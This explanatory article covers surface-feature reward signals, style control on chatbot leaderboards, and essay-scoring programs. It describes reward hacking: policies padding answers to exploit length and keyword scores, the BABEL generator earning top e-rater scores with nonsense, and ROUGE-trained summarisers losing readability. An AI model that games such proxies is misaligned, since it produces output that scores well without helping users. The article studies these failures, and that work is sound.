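# Hand-crafted features as a reward signal, and why language models replaced them as the evaluator

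## What is a reward signal built from hand-crafted features?

Developers train the language model behind a chatbot in stages. They train it to predict the next word across a very large body of text, then on example conversations, and then, in most current systems, by reinforcement learning. In that last stage, the model writes answers to prompts, each answer receives a number called the reward signal, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers with high numbers more likely. The model under training is called the policy, and it defines a probability distribution over the possible answers to a prompt. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) writes x for the prompt and y for the answer, so π(y | x) is the probability that the policy π produces y given x.

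This procedure does not specify where the number comes from. The easiest choice is to compute it from hand-crafted features, which are properties of a text that a person picks and a fixed rule measures, such as the word count, the share of the question's keywords that recur in the answer, or the number of punctuation marks. These are also surface features, because a short program can measure them without interpreting the text's meaning. A feature like word count serves as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a quality such as helpfulness that nobody knows how to compute directly.

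Other sources of reward have largely replaced such counts. A reward model is a language model fine-tuned on human comparisons of answers to output a score. An LLM judge is a language model that grades or compares answers according to written instructions, often a list of criteria called a rubric. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes such judges as a way to extend reinforcement learning to open-ended work such as creative writing. A verifiable reward comes from a rule that checks correctness, for instance whether a final answer matches the known one or whether code passes its tests.

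### From features to a score

The simplest way to turn several features into one number is to multiply each by a weight and add up the results:

r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + …

Here φ(x, y) is the list of measured features and w is the list of weights. Developers can set the weights by hand, but more often they fit them to preference pairs. Each pair consists of two answers to the same prompt and a label showing which one someone preferred.

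To get from scores to preferences one needs an assumption about how they relate, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every answer a positive strength, and the chance that answer i beats answer j is i's share of their combined strength. If the strength is e raised to the power of the score, this becomes

P(i preferred to j) = σ(r(x, i) − r(x, j)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

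The model's probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding 100 points to every score doesn't change it. The probability is 0.5 for a gap of 0, 0.73 for a gap of 1 and 0.88 for a gap of 2. The model simplifies preferences by placing all answers on one scale, so it cannot represent a person who prefers the first answer to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. Lambert calls it a useful approximation that often works well.

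With a linear score, fitting the Bradley–Terry model is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences. For each pair, the difference d is the chosen answer's features minus the rejected answer's, so anything the two answers share, such as the prompt, cancels out. The current weights w give the human choice a probability of p = σ(w · d), and fitting minimizes the average of −log p. Each pair adds a small multiple of (1 − p) · d to w. A pair that the score already gets right with confidence therefore barely changes the weights, while one it gets badly wrong moves them a lot towards the features that the chosen answer had more of.

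Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, used this method with fourteen features. They first rescaled each feature to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that its weight would show how important it was. Without rescaling, a weight per word and a weight per unit of keyword overlap are in different units, and comparing them means little. But only one of the features, the length of the answer, was a plain count. A language model graded the other thirteen, including readability and factuality.

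### A worked example

A reward signal might use three hand-crafted features, with fitted weights of 0.01 per word, 2 for keyword overlap (which runs from 0 to 1) and 0.05 per punctuation mark. Suppose it scores three answers to the same question. Answer A has 120 words, repeats 60 per cent of the question's keywords and contains 8 punctuation marks. Answer B has 40 words, repeats 30 per cent of the keywords and contains 3 punctuation marks. Answer C has 300 words, but it only rearranges the question's own terms, with heavy punctuation and no information.

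| Answer | Words | Keyword overlap | Punctuation marks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 0.6 | 8 | 1.2 + 1.2 + 0.4 = 2.8 |
| B | 40 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.15 = 1.15 |
| C | 300 | 1.0 | 40 | 3.0 + 2.0 + 2.0 = 7.0 |

A scores 1.65 higher than B, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a 0.84 probability that people prefer A. That estimate is reasonable, because a 120-word answer that keeps to the question's vocabulary is probably more useful than a 40-word answer that half ignores it. But B could be correct and A wrong, and none of the three features measures correctness.

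C then beats A by 4.2 points, which gives a probability of 0.985 that people prefer C. That is higher than the probability that they prefer A, a decent answer, to B, a thin one, even though C is empty of content. Of the 4.2 points, 1.8 come from the extra words, 1.6 from the extra punctuation and 0.8 from keyword overlap. Keyword overlap can add no more because it stops at 1, but the other two features have no upper limit, so another hundred words of similar text always add another point. The weights may work well for answers like A and B, but nobody collecting the preference pairs would have thought to include C.

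These invented weights make the score look sharper than real weights do. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) estimated weights for twelve features from 29,347 answers by 21 language models, which 1,396 people had rated from 1 to 100. They compared answers to the same prompt and fitted the ratings by linear regression, rather than fitting pairs by logistic regression. Length (the logarithm of the word count) had the largest weight, at 5.56 rating points per standard deviation, followed by similarity to the prompt, as measured by a small neural network, at 3.69. Lists and headings had a weight of 1.93, and phrases of refusal or disclaimer had a weight of −2.14. Expressions of caution made almost no difference.

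Chen and colleagues then used the weights to predict which of two answers from the same model a person had rated higher. The predictions were right for 54.8 per cent of 17,908 pairs, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. This is a hard test because two answers from one model tend to be similar, but it resembles training, where the competing answers all come from one policy. A score that typically gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.84 would need to be right about 84 per cent of the time to be well calibrated.

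### Ranking, selection and training

A developer can use the same score for different purposes. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) defines one list of eight features, including the answer's length, for classifying answers, reranking them and reinforcement learning. These uses differ in how much the score influences what gets written.

Ranking puts the least pressure on the score, because the answers already exist and a mistake means only one wrong entry in a list. Selection, or best-of-n sampling, adds pressure because the model writes several answers to a prompt and the user sees only the one with the highest score. The model doesn't change, so the score can only promote text that the model would have written anyway. If the model produces C once in ten thousand attempts, best-of-8 will almost never find it. Training removes that protection, because each round changes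 the distribution of the model's answers, and an answer that was rare at first can become the normal one.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tried all three uses with length as the only feature. Their data came from WebGPT (long answers to general questions, with human labels), Stack (technical questions and answers, with upvotes as labels) and RLCD (conversations with machine-made labels).

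One simple way to rank two answers is to predict that the longer one is preferred. This prediction was correct for 55.7 per cent of WebGPT pairs, 59.6 per cent of Stack pairs and 63.1 per cent of RLCD pairs.

To select by length, they drew eight answers from a model and kept the longest. OpenAI models prompted to act as annotators preferred the longest answer to the model's ordinary answer in 48, 57 and 52 per cent of cases on the three datasets. Only the 57 per cent result, on Stack, was a statistically significant gain.

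For training, they rewarded closeness to a target length L with the formula

r(y) = 1 − | length(y) / L − 1 |.

With the WebGPT target of 156 tokens (words or pieces of words), an answer of exactly that length gets a reward of 1, one of 78 tokens gets 0.5 and one of 312 gets 0. Unlike the score in the worked example, this reward has a peak. The trained models beat their own starting points in 56, 59 and 64 per cent of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues point out that the annotators may favour long answers. But this cannot fully explain the wins, because on WebGPT and RLCD the trained models' answers were shorter than the longest-of-eight answers and still won more often, so training on length had changed something besides length.

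### How training uses the score

In the basic update, the algorithm samples an answer and computes the small change to the model's parameters that would make that answer more likely. It then multiplies this change by the reward, a number that measures how good the answer was. A positive reward makes the answer more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Because the reward is only a multiplier, the algorithm works the same way however the reward is computed. A crude count can therefore replace a neural network as the source of the reward without any other change to the training loop.

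A raw reward makes a poor multiplier. All three scores in the worked example are positive, and used as they stand they would push the policy towards A, B and C alike. What the update needs is a comparison with some baseline. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), estimates the baseline with a second network that is typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimisation or GRPO, which samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses the group's own average:

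advantage of answer i = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

*DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 answers, but suppose a group has only three, A, B and C. Their mean score is 3.65 and the standard deviation is 2.46, which gives advantages of −0.35 for A, −1.02 for B and +1.36 for C. The update therefore makes A less likely. Without C, A would be the best answer and have a positive advantage, but C raises the mean above A's score.

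In the basic form of GRPO, every token of an answer receives that answer's advantage, so each repeated keyword and stray comma in C is reinforced as strongly as the rest. Because the formula divides by the spread, doubling all the weights would not change the advantages. A feature score barely better than chance produces updates as large as an excellent one. The exception is a group whose rewards are all equal, where every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal. *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), which still trains with GRPO, adds a small constant to the denominator, which keeps the division defined in that case.

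One more term usually goes into the objective. Developers keep a frozen copy of the model as it was before reinforcement learning, π₀, and charge the policy for moving away from it:

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over answers that the policy writes. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows when the policy favours text that the starting model would rarely produce. The coefficient β sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) write in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the policy among the kinds of answer on which the reward is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

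They also state the exact solution to this objective, in which the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y) / β). Suppose the starting model writes C a thousand times less often than A. With β = 1, the score gap of 4.2 multiplies the odds of C against A by about 67, so the policy still writes C much less often than A. With β = 0.5, the factor is about 4,400, and the policy writes C more than four times as often as A. The penalty holds back answers that the starting model rarely writes, regardless of their quality, so it would do little to prevent padding if the starting model often padded its answers.

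Singhal and colleagues ran their length-only training with and without the penalty. On RLCD, removing the penalty raised the average answer from 98 to 163 tokens and cut the win rate from 64 to 51 per cent, erasing almost all of the gain. On WebGPT, answers grew from 118 to 167 tokens and the win rate fell from 56 to 53 per cent. On Stack, removing it made almost no difference. They hypothesize that repetitive filler is far from what the starting model would write, so adding description lets the model reach the target length with less penalty.

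## Why do surface features predict which answer people prefer?

Surface features predict preferences because they tend to accompany things that people want from an answer. Suppose someone asks a chatbot why a washing machine won't drain. A twenty-word answer can cover cleaning the filter. A longer one can also cover a kinked hose, a failed pump, how to tell these faults apart, and when to call a repairer. Each extra point takes more words, so among answers written only to help, the longer one usually covers more.

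Keyword overlap predicts preference because it indicates relevance. Good advice on whether to pay off a credit card or join a pension plan will almost always include the words "card" and "pension", so an answer with none of the question's terms has probably strayed from the question. Overlap is mostly useful for detecting such bad answers, since nearly every answer on the topic contains the keywords and repeating them adds nothing.

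Punctuation and lists tend to appear in well-organized answers, since a writer who has separated the steps of a repair will usually number them. But part of their appeal depends on how the screen displays them. Markdown uses asterisks and hash signs to mark bold type, lists and headings, and the chat application behind Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) displays it as formatted text. Models that used Markdown inconsistently, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, tended to rank lower there. On a screen that showed the raw symbols, the same markup would look like clutter.

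### Quality, shortcuts and accidents

In all these explanations, the feature is a by-product of real quality. The same correlation can also appear because raters take shortcuts, or because whoever built the dataset put the feature there by accident.

Checking an answer takes work, but anyone can see at a glance that it is long and tidy, so people are tempted to judge it by those features. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and language models to rate machine-written answers with deliberate flaws. The raters favoured answers with factual errors over answers that were too short or ungrammatical.

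In Scale AI's data, users tended to prefer the answer that took longer to load, even after controlling for length and formatting. The delay can't improve the text, but Scale AI suggests that people may take it as a sign of deeper thought. It also allows that some unmeasured difference between slow and fast answers could explain the result.

A surface feature can predict the label by accident, without anyone rating the answers. For example, a developer might build preference pairs by labelling a large model's answer "chosen" and a small model's answer "rejected". If the large model happens to write longer answers, length predicts the label in almost every pair.

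The cause matters as soon as someone changes the feature on purpose. Having more to say takes more words, but adding words doesn't give a writer more to say. A simple model of the rater shows how far the two can come apart. For a pair of answers, let q be the difference in quality and ℓ the difference in length, and suppose that the rater leans towards the first answer by a·q + b·ℓ, plus chance. The weight a is for real quality and b is for the shortcut. An analyst who can't observe q, and runs a linear regression on length alone, gets

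measured effect of length = b + a · k,

where k is the average rise in quality per unit of extra length in that dataset. With a = 1, b = 0.05 and k = 0.2, the measured effect is 0.25. But someone who pads an answer with one unit of empty text raises the rater's leaning by only 0.05, and the quality by nothing. The other four fifths of the effect depend on k, which describes how the answers in the dataset happened to be written and paired. A different collection of answers could have a different k, or a negative one.

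### How often does the longer answer win?

The simplest test is to predict that people prefer the longer answer. This rule was right for 56 to 63 per cent of pairs on the datasets of Singhal and colleagues. *BLEUBERI*, a study of word-overlap rewards, reports that the rule agreed with Chatbot Arena users 65.1 per cent of the time.

These averages combine pairs of nearly equal length, where picking the longer answer is close to chance, with pairs where the gap is large. Scale AI found that an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer won 20 per cent of comparisons, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67 per cent. Users could also declare a tie. Excluding ties, the longer answer won about three times in four.

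Accuracy also depends on how much people agree with each other. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports a study in which seven readers compared 60 closely matched pairs of short stories. Two readers agreed on a pair only 53.8 per cent of the time, so there was little shared preference for any single rule to predict. However, an LLM judge's scores for the same stories did track features such as sentence length.

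The longer-answer rule may also overstate how much length itself matters, because the models that write long answers may be better in other ways. Separating the effect of length from the effect of model quality requires a regression.

### Taking style out of a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Its ranking comes from the Bradley–Terry model, with one strength s for each model instead of one score for each answer. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group that then ran the site, introduced an extension called style control:

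P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …).

Each z is the difference between the two answers in one style feature, and each γ is a fitted weight. LMSYS used four features: length in tokens and the numbers of Markdown lists, headings and bold elements. The fit can separate strength from style because a model's answer is longer than its opponent's in some votes and shorter in others. If the model does better when its answer is longer, the fit attributes that advantage to length, and s estimates how the model would do against an opponent writing in the same style.

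With raw differences, a 20-token gap would count the same between answers of 520 and 500 tokens as between answers of 40 and 20. LMSYS divided each difference by the two answers' total, (A − B) / (A + B), which gives about 0.02 for the first pair and 0.33 for the second. It then rescaled the results to make the weights comparable. The table shows the weights from August 2024 beside those from April 2025, when LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji counts and tone to the fit.

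| Feature | August 2024, all four features | August 2024, Markdown only | April 2025, with emoji and tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | not included | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | 0.020 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.044 | 0.029 |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.056 | 0.014 |

Length has by far the largest weight in both full fits. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, the 2024 weight implies that an answer one unit longer beats an equally strong model's answer about 56 per cent of the time. One more unit of lists gives only 51 per cent. The weight on lists was 0.111 in the Markdown-only column, which leaves out length, but 0.031 when the fit included length, so most of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for the long answers that contain them.

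The correction changed some models' rankings substantially in 2024. GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Newer models also moved in the 2025 fit, with Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropping and Claude 3.7 rising. The Llama model likely dropped because it was, in the words of the site's operators, "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

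Tone had a smaller effect than length, but it was still visible. A language model sorted the answers into five tones, and very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64 per cent of comparisons. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, in 54 per cent. Arena, as the site is now called, attributes the result for very negative answers to prompts such as "Roast me", where the user asks for hostility. A feature's effect can therefore depend on the prompt, and a single weight for all prompts averages over these differences.

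AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares each tested model's answers with a fixed baseline's, applies the same idea to win rates. Its length-controlled version fits a logistic regression with a term for the difference in length, sets that term to zero, and computes the win rate that remains. Suppose a model leads the baseline by 0.40 on the scale inside σ, and 0.25 of that comes from length. Its raw win rate is 60 per cent and its length-controlled win rate is 54 per cent. LMSYS gives the length term as

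tanh((A − B) / standard deviation of A − B).

The tanh function flattens out, so extra length hardly changes the correction once the gap is large. A gap of one standard deviation counts as 0.76, two as 0.96 and three as 0.995. Unlike the Chatbot Arena formula, this one gives the same correction for 520 tokens against 500 as for 40 against 20.

We can't tell from these regressions how much of the length effect people were right to reward. LMSYS warns that its analysis is observational and gives the example of a reasoning question, where a worked-out explanation makes the answer both longer and better. The strength s measures how good a model is on average, so it doesn't account for an unusually thorough answer to one question. Some of the reward for that thoroughness is included in the length weight, and correcting for length removes it along with the effect of raters' shortcuts. LMSYS proposed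 randomised trials to measure the effect of length itself.

The result also depends on which features the analyst counts as style. Scale AI's leaderboard controls for length, Markdown and loading time. With all three controls, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 1st to 4th and Claude Opus 4 rose from 6th to 3rd. Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking, which responds slowly, fell from 2nd to 7th when Scale AI controlled for loading time alone, but only to 3rd with all three.

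Arena still uses style control, which its *FAQ*, current in 2026, describes as an extension of the site's Bradley–Terry ranking. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found that the style weights were fairly stable up to July 2025. But according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the leaderboard for models that search the web went back to the plain Bradley–Terry fit in August 2025 because style affected those votes differently.

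In May 2026 Arena began to count votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons. It noticed that the answer on the left had an advantage, as did answers from models made by the same organisation as the model that wrote the earlier turns. Both factors predict which answer wins even though they aren't properties of the answer's text, so Arena added a term for each to the statistical model it fits to the votes.

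### Surface-feature audits of preference data

Leaderboards correct for style after people have voted. Someone building a preference dataset can check whether style predicts which answers people chose before training on the data, by comparing the chosen and rejected answers on countable features.

Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, ran such an audit on data for fine-tuning reward models. In two of their training sets, they deliberately labelled harmful advice as the preferred answer and sound advice as the rejected one. They set the length and amount of hedging for each batch without regard to the label, and found the sets roughly balanced, with preferred answers 6 to 9 per cent shorter and containing 2 to 3 per cent fewer hedging words.

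The results were very different for the control set, which contained 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers with the politer one labelled as preferred. The politer answer was 29 per cent longer on average and had 37 per cent more hedging words. It contained an exclamation mark in 41 per cent of pairs, while the other answer never did. It also tended to be less specific. In one pair, about headaches at work, the politer answer sympathises and recommends water and breaks, while the other names caffeine withdrawal and eye strain as possible causes.

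A reward model trained on such pairs could learn politeness, length, hedging or exclamation marks, since all of them fit the labels. Puri and Prakash found some evidence that their model had learned to favour hedging. On a separate test set, the correlation between the model's preferences and the difference in hedging words rose from 0.07 before training to 0.26 after training on the control set. They suggest that this may be one reason the trained model preferred harmful advice in 9.5 per cent of the test pairs, since the harmful answers in those pairs contained more hedging.

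Another audit covers *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether reward models can recognise what a particular user wants. Gemini 3 Flash wrote both answers in each of its 2,830 pairs, one to meet the user's personal criteria and one to avoid them. Ma, Gao and colleagues measured each answer's word overlap with the criteria using ROUGE, a family of scores that count shared words and word sequences. The chosen answers scored about 1.6 to 1.8 times as high as the rejected ones, for example 0.317 against 0.179 on questions about art and entertainment.

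Quality produces this overlap, because an answer that deals with a criterion will normally use its words. A program that counted those words could still rank many pairs correctly without checking whether the answer dealt with the criterion well. The reward models in the main test could not count them, because they never saw the criteria, but they might have used other surface cues. Ma and colleagues therefore trained two simple classifiers on style alone. One used the frequencies of 150 function words such as "the" and "of", and the other used five measures including length and punctuation density. The classifiers identified the chosen answer in 61 to 65 per cent of cases.

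Ma and colleagues conclude that style alone cannot reliably separate the answers, but that reading is generous because three general-purpose Skywork reward models scored only 61 to 72 per cent on the same benchmark. The classifiers had an advantage because they were trained on the benchmark's own labels. Their accuracy therefore shows that the data contains style cues, but not that the reward models used them.

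One test of the reward models themselves used another language model to rewrite every answer with the same meaning but different vocabulary and sentence structure. Word overlap between the two answers in a pair fell from 0.404 to 0.344, while the accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 percentage points. This is good evidence that the models weren't relying on particular phrases. It is weaker evidence about length, because a rewrite that keeps every point probably keeps most of the length too. A model that simply favoured the longer answer could therefore pass the test. Ruling that out would require rewriting both answers to the same length.

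## What happened when writing was scored on surface features?

### Project Essay Grade

Computers began grading essays on surface features in the 1960s. Ellis Page started Project Essay Grade at the University of Connecticut in December 1964. Computers then couldn't judge whether a student had chosen the right words, so Page looked for things they could count. In the 1967 paper *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*, Page called a quality that matters to a human judge a "trin" (for intrinsic) and a measurable stand-in for it a "prox" (for approximation). For example, apt word choice is a trin, and the proportion of uncommon words is a prox for it.

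At least four teachers independently graded each of 272 essays by students at an American high school. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and a program measured thirty proxes in each one. Multiple regression then found the weights that best predicted the teachers' grades, giving a linear score w · φ fitted to grades instead of preference pairs. The table shows how some of the proxes correlated with the grades.

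| Prox | Correlation with teachers' grades |
|---|---|
| Variation in word length | 0.53 |
| Average word length | 0.51 |
| Commas | 0.34 |
| Length in words | 0.32 |
| Paragraphs | 0.06 |
| Average sentence length | 0.04 |
| Spelling errors | −0.21 |
| Apostrophes | −0.23 |
| Common words | −0.48 |

Some of these correlations are easy to explain as by-products of skill. A student with a large vocabulary will use more long words and fewer common ones. Apostrophes most likely correlated with lower grades because weaker writers used more contractions, since an apostrophe doesn't itself make an essay worse. Regression works without an explanation, because any feature that varies with the grades can improve the prediction.

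Together, the thirty proxes had a correlation of 0.71 with the teachers' combined grades, so they accounted for about half of the variation in those grades. In a stricter test, Page took the weights from 138 essays and used them to grade 138 essays by other students. Four human judges graded the same essays. Correlations between pairs of the five judges, counting the computer, ranged from 0.44 to 0.61, and Page concluded that the computer was indistinguishable from the people.

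Human judges, however, disagree so much that matching one is a low standard. Education Week (1995), reporting on a later article by Page and a colleague, gave the usual correlation between two judges as about 0.50 or 0.60.

Critics had predicted that a computer would fail at judging creativity. To test this, Page had English teachers rate 256 essays on five traits, with eight teachers rating each essay, and fitted the same thirty proxes to each trait. The correlation was 0.71 for creativity, slightly higher than the 0.69 for mechanics (such as spelling and punctuation). Commas and word lengths probably predicted creativity ratings only because essays rated high on one trait tended to be rated high on the others, so any predictor of general quality would work for all five.

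Page acknowledged that the programs largely ignored word order. Shuffling an essay's words would not change its length, average word length or share of common words. Page hoped to add programs that would parse sentences, work out what pronouns referred to and compare the essay's content with a model answer, but several of the necessary techniques didn't yet work well. In the meantime, the weights worked well for grading essays by students who were writing for their teachers and had no reason to write for the computer.

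### E-rater and the essays that meant nothing

That changed when testing organisations began to use such programs in real examinations. Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE for applicants to graduate school, has used a program called e-rater since 1999. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes a version that computes a weighted average of ten features. Four are rates of error in grammar, usage, mechanics and style. Two measure how rare and how long the words are, and two compare the essay's vocabulary with that of essays that people have already graded.

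The remaining two features, organisation and development, generally have the largest weights. For organisation, e-rater looks for the parts of a standard five-paragraph essay, such as a thesis, three main points and a conclusion. Development is the average length of those parts. A student can therefore raise the development score by writing more in each part, whether or not the extra text develops the ideas.

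Attali and Burstein tested e-rater on more than 25,000 essays from ten testing programmes. In nine of the ten, e-rater agreed with a human grader at least as well as another human grader did. Its scores were also consistent across essays by the same student. For almost 2,000 students who had each written two essays, the correlation between the two e-rater scores was 0.59, about the same as when each essay's score was the average of two human grades.

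They also warned against reading too much into agreement with human graders. They wrote that a program which looked only at an essay's length was commonly found to agree with people almost as well as people agreed with each other, and added, "Clearly, such a system is not valid." High agreement doesn't show whether a program measures the quality of writing or something that merely accompanies it.

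The correlation between length and grades also depends on the examination. Perelman's *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments* compared results from essay tests with different time limits. When students had 25 minutes to write on an unfamiliar subject, length accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in scores. This fell to about 20 per cent with an hour and to 10 per cent or less with 72 hours. In one psychology class, where students wrote untimed essays with a word limit, it was only 1.7 per cent. The most likely reason is that the conditions changed k in the earlier formula for the measured effect of length, b + a · k, since writing a lot in 25 minutes takes fluency but almost anyone can fill the pages in three days.

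ETS knew people might try to exploit e-rater. For *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001), experts in writing and language technology wrote essays they expected e-rater to score too high or too low. They found it easier to get a score that was too high, and could do so by repeating the same paragraphs over and over. ETS added flags to later versions in response, according to a 2014 summary by Powers, Burstein and colleagues.

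Les Perelman, who had directed writing programmes at MIT, wanted to find out whether a meaningless essay could get a high score. In 2014 he and three undergraduates built the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language Generator, or BABEL, in four weeks, meeting once a week. They designed it largely around the features that Attali and Burstein had published. A user enters up to three keywords, and BABEL produces an essay with plausible sentence structure and many rare words. E-rater gave the maximum score of 6 to a BABEL essay containing the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration."

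Perelman's *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (2020) reports the scores of 38 BABEL essays submitted to ETS's GRE practice website. All received at least 4 out of 6, and 16 received a 6. Length mattered here too. BABEL normally generated about 500 words, but e-rater accepted up to 1,000, so Perelman made longer essays by mixing the paragraphs of two shorter ones. Of the 16 essays that received a 6, 14 had between 950 and 999 words. By contrast, several early scoring programs had given the 271-word Gettysburg Address only 2s and 3s.

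BABEL also worked on other products. Cody (2014), in *Computerized Grading*, describes a radio interview in which the presenter suggested the topic "Fair Elections Act". BABEL's essay scored 5.4 out of 6, in the 90th percentile. The National Education Policy Center reports the same score for a BABEL essay about privacy, so one of the two accounts may have the wrong essay. Neither account names the product.

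These essays are real versions of answer C in the worked example. Long words, correct spelling and well-formed paragraphs all raise a linear score, even when the sentences make no sense.

### A detector for BABEL

ETS researchers then tried to detect such essays. For *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (2018), Cahill, Chodorow and Flor generated 106,239 BABEL essays for 100 questions from five exam tasks. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5 and flagged none of them. A 2016 version, with new features for coherence and grammar, gave somewhat lower scores on three of the tasks. Cahill and colleagues wrote that these scores were still much higher than the essays deserved.

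For comparison, they selected essays by real students that had similar e-rater scores. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, to distinguish the two groups using e-rater's features. It correctly classified all 41,260 essays that it hadn't seen in training.

A classifier could easily detect BABEL's essays using the same features that failed to expose them in a linear score. The linear score always gives more points for rarer words, while a classifier can learn that no student uses words as rare as BABEL's. Cahill and colleagues measured how much BABEL's essays differed from students' on each feature, using a statistic that is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. For vocabulary sophistication it was 1.00 on every task. For mechanics it was at most 0.37, since good students also make few spelling mistakes.

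A detector is useful in an examination only if it rarely flags honest students' essays. This one flagged 90 of 434,656 real examination essays, according to the paper's results table. (The abstract gives 76, the figure for one of the five tasks.) Human graders had given 89 of the 90 the lowest score or marked them unscorable. In a high-stakes examination, a flagged essay would go to another human grader.

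Cahill and colleagues also tried a measure that comes closer to meaning. They represented each word as a list of numbers, learned from a large collection of news articles, so that words with related uses had similar lists. They averaged the similarity between all pairs of content words in an essay. Students' essays scored higher than BABEL's on all five tasks, but the two groups overlapped considerably on a task that asked for a summary of two sources.

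Perelman replied that the detector "solves a problem that does not exist," because students cannot run BABEL in an examination room. They can, however, memorise long words and learn to pad their paragraphs, and he argued that the detector would almost certainly miss essays written that way. The scores had also changed little. Perelman noted that the newer e-rater still gave a 5 to about three quarters of the BABEL essays for what was probably a teachers' examination, and to almost all of those for the summary task.

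Cahill and colleagues had already conceded part of this. They wrote that students were unlikely to produce anything like a BABEL essay, and that an essay containing a little nonsense would be harder to detect than one made entirely of it. But they doubted that a little nonsense would raise the score as much. In an earlier ETS study, researchers replaced up to 5 per cent of an essay's words with longer, rarer synonyms, and 80 to 90 per cent of the scores stayed the same. Perelman objected that this changed only ten words in a 200-word essay.

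Real examinations provide some evidence, though it isn't conclusive. ETS researchers found that e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China more than half a point higher, on average, than human graders did. They suggested that this might be partly because some coaching schools teach students to memorise large chunks of text. A human grader may notice that such a passage is off topic, but e-rater would still reward its grammar and structure. Perelman suggested that the gap might also arise because e-rater misses about half of all errors in the use of "a" and "the".

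Perelman has the stronger argument about what e-rater measures, because adding a detector for one kind of nonsense doesn't change the scoring rule. But the GRE limited the damage by having a person grade each essay too. If the two scores disagreed, a second person's score replaced e-rater's. When a developer trains a language model on a feature score, usually no person checks each answer.

### Summaries trained on word overlap

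Researchers in automatic summarisation had a more sophisticated score than word counts, called ROUGE. It compares a summary with a reference answer, usually written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that the two share, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, allowing gaps. The usual version of each score balances the proportion of the reference that the summary covers and the proportion of the summary that comes from the reference, so adding unrelated text lowers the score.

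ROUGE is still a surface feature. Suppose the reference is "the court rejected the appeal on Monday" and a model writes "the court allowed the appeal on Monday". Six of the seven words match, so ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L are both 0.86, even though the summary states the opposite of what happened. A correct paraphrase with different words would score much lower.

In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) tested the effect of training a model directly on this score. They first trained a neural network in the usual way, to predict each next word of human summaries of CNN and Daily Mail news articles. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning, using ROUGE-L as the reward.

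The network wrote two summaries of each article, one by sampling and the other by always taking the most probable next word. The update made the sampled summary more likely if its ROUGE-L score was higher than the other's and less likely if it was lower, in proportion to the difference. The second summary's score served as the baseline, as the group average does in GRPO.

Paulus and colleagues then had people rate the summaries of 100 test articles on a scale from 1 to 10, with five people rating each summary. The raters could see the original article and the human summary, but they didn't know which model had written each summary. A third model in the comparison combined reinforcement learning with ordinary training.

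| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both combined | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Of the three models, the one trained only on the reward had the best ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores but by far the worst readability. It also had the lowest ratings for relevance, the quality that word overlap should track best.

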